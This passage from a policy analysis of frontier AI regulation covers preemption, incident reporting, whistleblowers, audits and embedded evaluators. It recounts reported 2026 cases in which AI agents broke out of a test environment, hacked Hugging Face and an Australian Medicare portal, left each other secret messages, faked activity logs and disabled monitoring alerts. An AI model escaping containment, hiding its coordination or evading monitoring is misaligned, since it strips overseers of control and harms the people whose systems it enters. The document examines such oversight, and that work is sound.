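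Federal preemption could weaken overall protection if Congress passed a modest standard and blocked states from adding to it. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office identified the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. The preemption in the June draft would have expired after three years, but the July bill's has no end date.

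The clause would still let states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which probably include the public nuisance and unfair competition laws used in California's suit against OpenAI. A state law that only required a particular safeguard might also be allowed, since it would not clearly concern disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The clause would probably block a state licensing system, because the bill expressly covers requirements for certification or approval by outsiders.

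Critics attacked the June draft for similar reasons. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze.

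On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would reverse the July approach. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. The full text matters because the July summary and the July bill differed on whether frameworks had to meet the federal minimum.

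Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises another question about a federal floor: who decides whether a state law is "more protective"? For example, a state might require stricter audits than Congress but allow more time to report an incident. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or rule by rule, and the two methods might give different answers. ARI prefers comparing them rule by rule. A developer that met a federal rule would also satisfy a state one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

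Industry groups want one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging what three similar laws cost a few very large developers. The differences between the three laws are currently small for those companies, but they could grow if each state set its own adequacy standard.

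OpenAI also wants federal law to preempt state rules on frontier safety, once Congress has built on the state laws and given CAISI a formal role. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at a panel on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Ordinary legal rules could then resolve any direct conflicts. This would give companies much of the consistency they want, but only if Congress agreed to a high standard.

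### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to become law in its current form. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was still rewriting the preemption clause. Any bill that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

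Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and has said he would reject a federal standard that acted as a ceiling. He also wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, plans to propose a ban on superintelligent AI.

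But Trump can veto anything Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Sanders told McQue that Trump might still be open to AI safety rules because he "changes his mind every day". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for requiring developers to have risk-based frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A federal floor could win over Democrats who disliked the July bill, but it could also lose Republicans and companies that supported that bill mainly to get a single national standard.

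States may act sooner. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, plans to bring back a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable". His bill would require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, so even if it passes, developers would still decide whether their own safeguards are adequate.

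## How can a regulator learn what happens inside a company it cannot observe?

To judge a developer's safeguards, a regulator has to know what they are and how well they work. The developer has most of this information, and the regulator learns only what the developer chooses or is required to disclose, plus whatever becomes public. Economists call this an information asymmetry.

California's law does little to help the state learn what happens inside AI companies, because it gives the state no power to inspect them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement has to rely on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

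Without inspections, regulators mostly rely on incident reports, regular summaries of internal risks, whistleblowers and compulsory requests for information. A company that wants to hide something can weaken all four, so it matters whether it would benefit from hiding a failure.

### When does concealment pay?

Suppose a developer discovers a failure that it must report by law. If it stays silent, it gains G, such as the revenue from a product it would otherwise have to withdraw. The regulator has a probability p of finding out and imposing a fine, F, so silence costs the developer p × F on average. A company that cares only about money will conceal the failure when G is greater than p × F.

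The table below assumes a hypothetical developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, or about $164 million a day, and a 10% chance of detection. The last column also assumes that an honest report would cost the developer one day's revenue, for example because it would take its products offline to fix the fault.

| Maximum penalty | Fine if caught (F) | Expected penalty at 10% | Chance of detection needed to deter a $164 million gain |
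|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | Not possible, even at 100% |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | $18 million | About 91% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.8 billion | $180 million | About 9% |

The first row is California's maximum fine for a single violation, which this developer would earn back in less than nine minutes. That fine is smaller than the gain even if the state catches every offender, so better detection can't fix the problem. The second row applies the daily fine in the July text of the FRONTIER Act to about six months of silence. Only the third row, the EU's maximum, makes honesty slightly cheaper than silence at a 10% chance of detection.

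Actual fines could be much lower than these maximums. Even if a California court counted 80 unreported incidents as separate violations, the maximum would be $80 million and the expected penalty only $8 million.

The formula leaves out reputation, which can encourage or discourage disclosure. Customers and investors may punish a cover-up more harshly than the original failure, but an honest report can drive them away too. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An executive can't shift a prison sentence or a ruined career onto shareholders, so personal liability may deter concealment when a company fine does not.

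Leniency for companies that come forward can also change the result, but only if the penalty for concealment is large. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can offer anyone who confesses a guaranteed fine equal to, or slightly below, the expected fine for staying silent. Offenders then have a reason to confess, and the regulator spends less on investigations. In the example above, the EU could offer a fine just under $180 million for a prompt confession. California could offer one just under $100,000, but a company that risks so little by staying silent has little reason to accept.

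A court can also order disgorgement, which makes a company give up any profits the court finds it made through misconduct. California is seeking this in its lawsuit against OpenAI, along with civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. For a large company, disgorgement could matter far more than the penalties.

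All of this assumes that the law required a report in the first place. If it did not, the fine for silence is zero.

### What does a developer have to report?

California requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, including theft, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third kind, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, covers only disasters, because the law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

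The remaining kind covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, since developers need to run such tests without reporting every result.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added the injury condition in the bill's final amendments. The condition removes some of the most informative events from the reporting system. A thief could copy the weights of a dangerous model, and the developer would have no duty under this law to report the theft until someone was hurt, by which time the thief could have made any number of copies.

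Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept broader reporting duties. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines in California and the EU, and New York's shorter one.

| Regime | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
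| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU Code also requires a company to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events. That would help the AI Office learn from one company's failure before another company repeats it.

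The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require more reporting than California law does. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists theft of model weights and loss of control as reportable incidents and does not mention injury as a condition. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, so a report could arrive before any harm occurred. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

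### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in an attack on Hugging Face. Legislators had written reporting laws for this kind of event, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out two of California's four categories. The damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out a third and leaves only deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes findings by METR that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability rather than their willingness to deceive.

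A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the agents wanted a better test result, and that cheating on a test doesn't show an increased risk of mass casualties. A lawyer for the state could reply that agents that can escape, coordinate and hide what they did pose that risk. The statute doesn't settle the argument. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the breach did not trigger the law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

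California's earlier bill, the vetoed S.B. 1047, might have produced a clearer result. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed S.B. 1047 would have covered the breach because it contained several ways to trigger a report.

Timing is also a problem, because California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping.

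If the deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery, the company with the worst monitoring gets the most time. The deadline could instead start when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. This would also reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems, although a regulator would need the developer's logs to prove when the developer should have noticed.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates the company's announcement to 21 July. Hugging Face had traced the agents' activity back to 9 July, only 12 days earlier, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have made no difference. A report when the agents first gained unauthorised access to the internet might have prompted someone to ask how well OpenAI's test environment was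 containing them, but S.B. 53 does not require one for an escape that injures nobody.

The EU Code fits the breach better because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches does not require death or injury. A regulator might still have to show that OpenAI's duties under the Code covered an experimental model it had not released in Europe.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security. Under this proposal, an event could count as a potential serious incident even if no one was hurt. However, only the developer would see the results of its monitoring,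 so the state would learn about an escape only if the law also required the developer to report what it found.

### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint says OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The complaint also says that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and others identified further attacks, including some on foreign government databases of sensitive health information. If so, OpenAI could not have warned Australia before mid-July, weeks after some of the access may have taken place.

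This case fits California's definitions even less well than the Hugging Face breach. Access to health records can seriously harm the people in them, but it isn't a bodily injury, and it would rarely cause $1 billion in damage. Unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the law's test, OpenAI probably had nothing to report under S.B. 53.

A report might not have helped Australia anyway, because S.B. 53 sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and does not require developers to notify the victim. The EU Code sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to fundamental rights, which could include large-scale access to health records, but those reports go to the AI Office in Brussels. Australian officials would have to rely on a foreign agency to pass the warning on.

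Victims need a prompt warning more than a full explanation. A government that knows someone has been inside a health system can check what they saw, block the way in and warn patients. Data-breach laws often require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know that an AI agent got in, and the developer may have the only record of it. Requiring developers to warn affected organisations directly, wherever they are, would close this gap without a regulator having to decide whether the incident was catastrophic.

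### What companies disclose about internal use

Unlike incident reports, regular summaries are supposed to reveal dangerous conditions before an event occurs. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are the main example, and New York will require them too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's page on the duty, repeats the statute's requirement for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and does not specify what an assessment must cover. A company that studied the risk thoroughly would have more to disclose than one that barely studied it.

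*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) examines what these summaries should contain. It focuses on models that carry out "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Earlier studies usually defined internal deployment as the use of a model available only inside the company. This paper also covers publicly available models, because a released model can do just as much damage if it has access to the systems that train its successor.

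One proposal sorts the useful information into four categories. On capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models differ from its public ones and how much of its computing power they use. On usage, it would report which tasks the models perform and how long they work without human direction, from seconds to days. On safety measures, it would describe its monitoring and how it has tried to defeat that monitoring. On governance, it would report who has access to the models, what uses it prohibits and what it does when a model behaves worryingly.

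Since some of this is burdensome or commercially sensitive, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how would it respond?
- Broadly, how do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

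The last question may be the most useful to a regulator because the answer is a number the regulator can track. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the regulator would know that the company was handing control of its training process to its models, even if every safeguard looked unchanged on paper.

The Hugging Face breach shows a weakness in this shortlist. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in June about its safety measures, the company could have described its isolated test environments and its monitoring, and might have believed that they worked. The regulator would have learned more by asking how OpenAI had tried to break them. Charnock and colleagues include that question in their full list but not among their four priorities. Their definition also may not cover a model that is only being tested, since it isn't yet doing privileged work. S.B. 53 is similarly ambiguous, because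 a company could argue that testing a model is not "internal use".

#### Secrecy and timing

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. News that a rival had moved much of its computing power to automated research could push other companies to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish short summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators through secure channels. Much of this information is less secret than it seems. Anthropic, for example, has already published its staff's estimate that an internal model made them about four times as productive.

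A company that must disclose every weakness it finds may search less thoroughly to avoid embarrassment. Confidential reports reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the regulator may still object to what it reads. S.B. 53 already keeps the summaries companies submit confidential, so outside experts can't point out what a summary leaves out.

The timing of reports involves a similar trade-off. A regulator can easily enforce a fixed schedule, but a model's abilities or access can change greatly in three months. Reports triggered by a significant change are more informative, but the developer decides what counts as significant. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. A company could keep the report short if little had changed.

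Even quarterly reports would not catch a fast-moving failure, such as the activity inside Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. They are useful for tracking slower trends that make such a failure more likely, such as growing autonomy or shrinking human review.

Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may be unable to verify any of these reports without access to the models and the systems around them, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because each report creates a written record that could later count against them. This is too optimistic where the maximum fine is $1 million. The record can also hurt a developer only if evidence from another source contradicts it.

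### Whistleblowers

Employees are one source of evidence about what happens inside a company. They can report problems that no form covers and explain what a document means.

The more people who know about a failure, the harder it is to conceal. If 10 employees know and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, the figure used in the example above. If 100 employees know, it rises to about 63%. Real employees don't decide independently, since they share managers, friends and a financial stake in the company. But the calculation shows why a company might limit knowledge of an incident to a small group, and why it matters which employees the law protects.

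S.B. 53 gives special protection to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Kodama and Chen, these employees may go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated S.B. 53. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them from speaking.

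Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. The channel could resolve some problems without a regulator, but it could also give the company early warning that someone is unhappy, so its value depends on whether staff trust the promise of anonymity.

Few people qualify for special whistleblower protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might be the first to see an AI agent operating where it shouldn't, but may not qualify if managing catastrophic risk isn't part of the job.

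The engineer would still have some protection. Kodama and Chen point out that an older California law covers every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of any state or federal statute, including S.B. 53. An engineer would therefore be protected when reporting that the company had broken its own safety framework or made misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but would have less protection when reporting behaviour that was dangerous and legal. The narrow definition of an incident also limits this protection, because if the law did not require the company to report an escape, its failure to do so is not a violation that an employee can expose.

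Both protections are also limited to employees based in California. Workers whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection under the Whistleblowing Directive since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for reports. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to remind staff of their whistleblowing policy every year and not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks. A contractor in another country could easily fall outside all of these rules.

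A tip is useful only if the regulator can check it, because an employee may see one part of a large system and misunderstand it, or may have a grievance against a manager. A regulator that receives a credible tip therefore needs a way to obtain the company's records.

### Demanding the records

Companies that stay outside the EU's Code of Practice can expect the European Commission to make more use of its power to demand documents from them. According to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model throughout its life. Regular disclosure therefore benefits developers, because a regulator that already has good information has less reason to ask for more.

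American states have had to use general investigative powers or simple requests. In August 2026, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went further with a subpoena, a formal legal demand, announced on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

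During the investigation, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the California Attorney General's office, but it had publicly reported only 27 of them when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the cases. Not all of them were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. But nobody outside the company could judge how serious they were without the details, which the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide.

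OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand how its models behave. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena.

Whichever side is right, the process was slow. Almost seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, California said it still had mostly public material and redacted messages. AI developers can train, test and release a model in about that time. The state also began its inquiry only after Hugging Face had detected the attack. Without such a lead, an investigator might not know which company to ask or what to ask for.

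A standing duty to keep records would make these demands more effective. The EU Code requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years, so the AI Office can re-examine old cases when a new one reveals a pattern. If the law doesn't treat an escape as an incident, the company may never write an account of it for an investigator to request.

### What the company itself does not know

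Reports, tips and subpoenas all rely on what someone at the company already knows. But the events of 2026 showed that a developer may not know what its own models are doing. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents acted deceptively, this may be the clearest example so far of California's fourth kind of incident. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

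Rost argues that disclosure achieves less when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. If a company keeps a simple system secret, a regulator can make it publish how the system works. But if the model behaves differently under test, the company's own evidence is wrong, and publishing all of it can still mislead the regulator. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on one person's assessment of six cases, which also differ in how well governments designed their oversight. The distinction between secrecy and faulty evidence is still useful, because a larger fine can make a company more honest about its test results without making the tests more accurate.

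Penalties can give companies a reason to improve their monitoring, as long as ignorance is not a defence. Companies also have to act on what they detect. During the escape on 20 September, OpenAI's systems detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. The training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

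## Can outside auditors and evaluators do the checking?

If a regulator can't see inside an AI company, independent experts might be able to look on its behalf. They could be auditors that the law requires the company to hire, government testers, or researchers who spend a few months in the company's offices. Their value to a regulator depends on which of three tasks they take on.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for biological weapons risk before each release. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks that staff ran the test and responded to the result as the framework required. In a capability evaluation, testers find out for themselves how much the model could help an attacker. In an adequacy review, experts judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for a model with those abilities. Even an excellent capability evaluation can't show whether staff follow the framework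 day to day.

### How a compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) works through the practical choices in voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning. An audit required by law would involve much the same steps.

The reviewer first sets the scope by turning the framework into questions with checkable answers. A promise to "test thoroughly" is too vague to audit as written, but a reviewer could translate it into a list of controls and check whether each is in place. For example, the controls might be that a named team ran the biological tests before the release date and that a safety committee recorded its decision. A reviewer could also score how mature each process is. Checking against the framework's own text takes less effort, but if a promise is vague, the reviewer may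 have to report that nobody can tell whether the company kept it.

The next issue is access to records, of which Homewood and colleagues list four kinds: documents on how the company plans to govern itself, internal reports on how it carries out those plans, evidence of what staff do in practice, and technical material such as code and monitoring systems. But wide access is risky because a reviewer could leak or lose sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce the risk by logging which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

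Reviewers also interview staff, who sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or own shares that will rise in value if a release goes ahead. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who don't believe it will probably tell reviewers less.

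The reviewer then compares the evidence with each control and reports where the company departed from its framework. Clearing a company that broke its rules is more dangerous than faulting one that followed them, because it creates false confidence. The company also has to decide how it will respond to a bad finding. In the strictest approach Homewood and colleagues suggest, it would delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complied in key areas.

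Finally, the company decides how much to publish, from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues' most thorough option is to publish a summary and share the details privately with key stakeholders. They suggest a review every 12 months.

The belief that reviews would improve compliance is based on research in other workplaces, where employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. There is no comparable evidence from AI companies yet.

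### Illinois requires audits

Illinois law requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. These reports would give Illinois's Attorney General a regular outside account of where a developer had departed from its framework, which California's Attorney General doesn't get.

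Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an auditor who checks compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses the company's internal controls, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions only the Act's framework requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors examining "model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to a review of whether the safeguards are adequate. But the statute, as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it, calls for "an independent audit of compliance", so a developer could probably object if an auditor tried to grade its safeguards.

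The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI auditors haven't had decades to agree on these, as financial auditors have, so whoever does the first Illinois audits will have a lot of influence over what counts as good practice.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, though legislators in both states considered them. California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have required annual audits. An early version of the state's S.B. 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the clause shortly before passing the bill in September 2025. New York's legislature dropped a similar clause from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025.

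The sponsors of both bills probably conceded the audit requirement because they needed a governor's signature and faced strong industry opposition. An audit was one of the most expensive and intrusive duties in either bill, so it was an obvious one to give up. Critics could also reasonably ask who was qualified to do the work.

Requiring audits was easier in Illinois a year later. California had already made the largest developers publish frameworks, so auditors would have something to check, and the 2028 start date gave them time to prepare. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. With those margins, the sponsors had little need to drop the audits to win votes.

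### California regulates the auditors first

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, although S.B. 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one.

S.B. 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation, which must address technical expertise and conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to use an IVO, but the law gives them a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the defendant that followed the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

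An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, as the source of the bill.

The companion law, A.B. 1405, works more like professional registration. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits it covers. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this, so an auditor could apparently finish a favourable report and then apply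 for a job at the company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* reports that industry associations opposed the 2025 version. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records that state officials expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

### Outside evaluation in the EU Code and the FRONTIER Act

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to doing their own testing. A company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe on that risk as an earlier model that has been through the Code's full process. The second is when the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days,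 and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but signatories lose little if the shortage continues.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require some developers to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge their safeguards, in addition to annual compliance audits. The IVO requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

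The developer would have to give an IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request, including for models it uses only internally. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protected trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. It would have to send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings.

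The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved methods, or let those methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. That exception would give an IVO good reason to record any problem it suspects.

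But losing its licence would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced for careless work. The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person, or the family of someone who died, could prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but the bill goes further and would probably shield even a grossly negligent IVO from liability.

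### Government testers

In their voluntary testing, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate capabilities and probe safeguards, but they don't audit whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Governments fund both bodies, so they don't depend on the developer for income.

Outside testers can find serious problems that a developer has missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who exploited them could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The case also shows how much such testing relies on the developer's goodwill, since OpenAI chose to grant access, fix the flaws and publish the result.

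### Embedded evaluators

Testing shortly before release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began while OpenAI was still developing its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the breach to argue that evaluators should work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is right about the timing.

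In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in evaluators on those terms, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the negotiations that followed, reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Within days, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text.

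Anthropic has since given the first evaluators access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.

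The OpenAI projects are short and limited in scope. Transluce has six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and time periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

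In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee who notices something odd in a neighbouring project can usually ask about it, while an Apollo researcher's question may fall outside the agreement. However, OpenAI calls this a first phase, and it announced the work too recently for anyone to judge it by its findings.

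### Who chooses and pays?

In almost all of these arrangements, the developer chooses who will examine it.

| Arrangement | Main task | Compulsory? | Who chooses the outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compliance | Yes, from 2028 | Developer |
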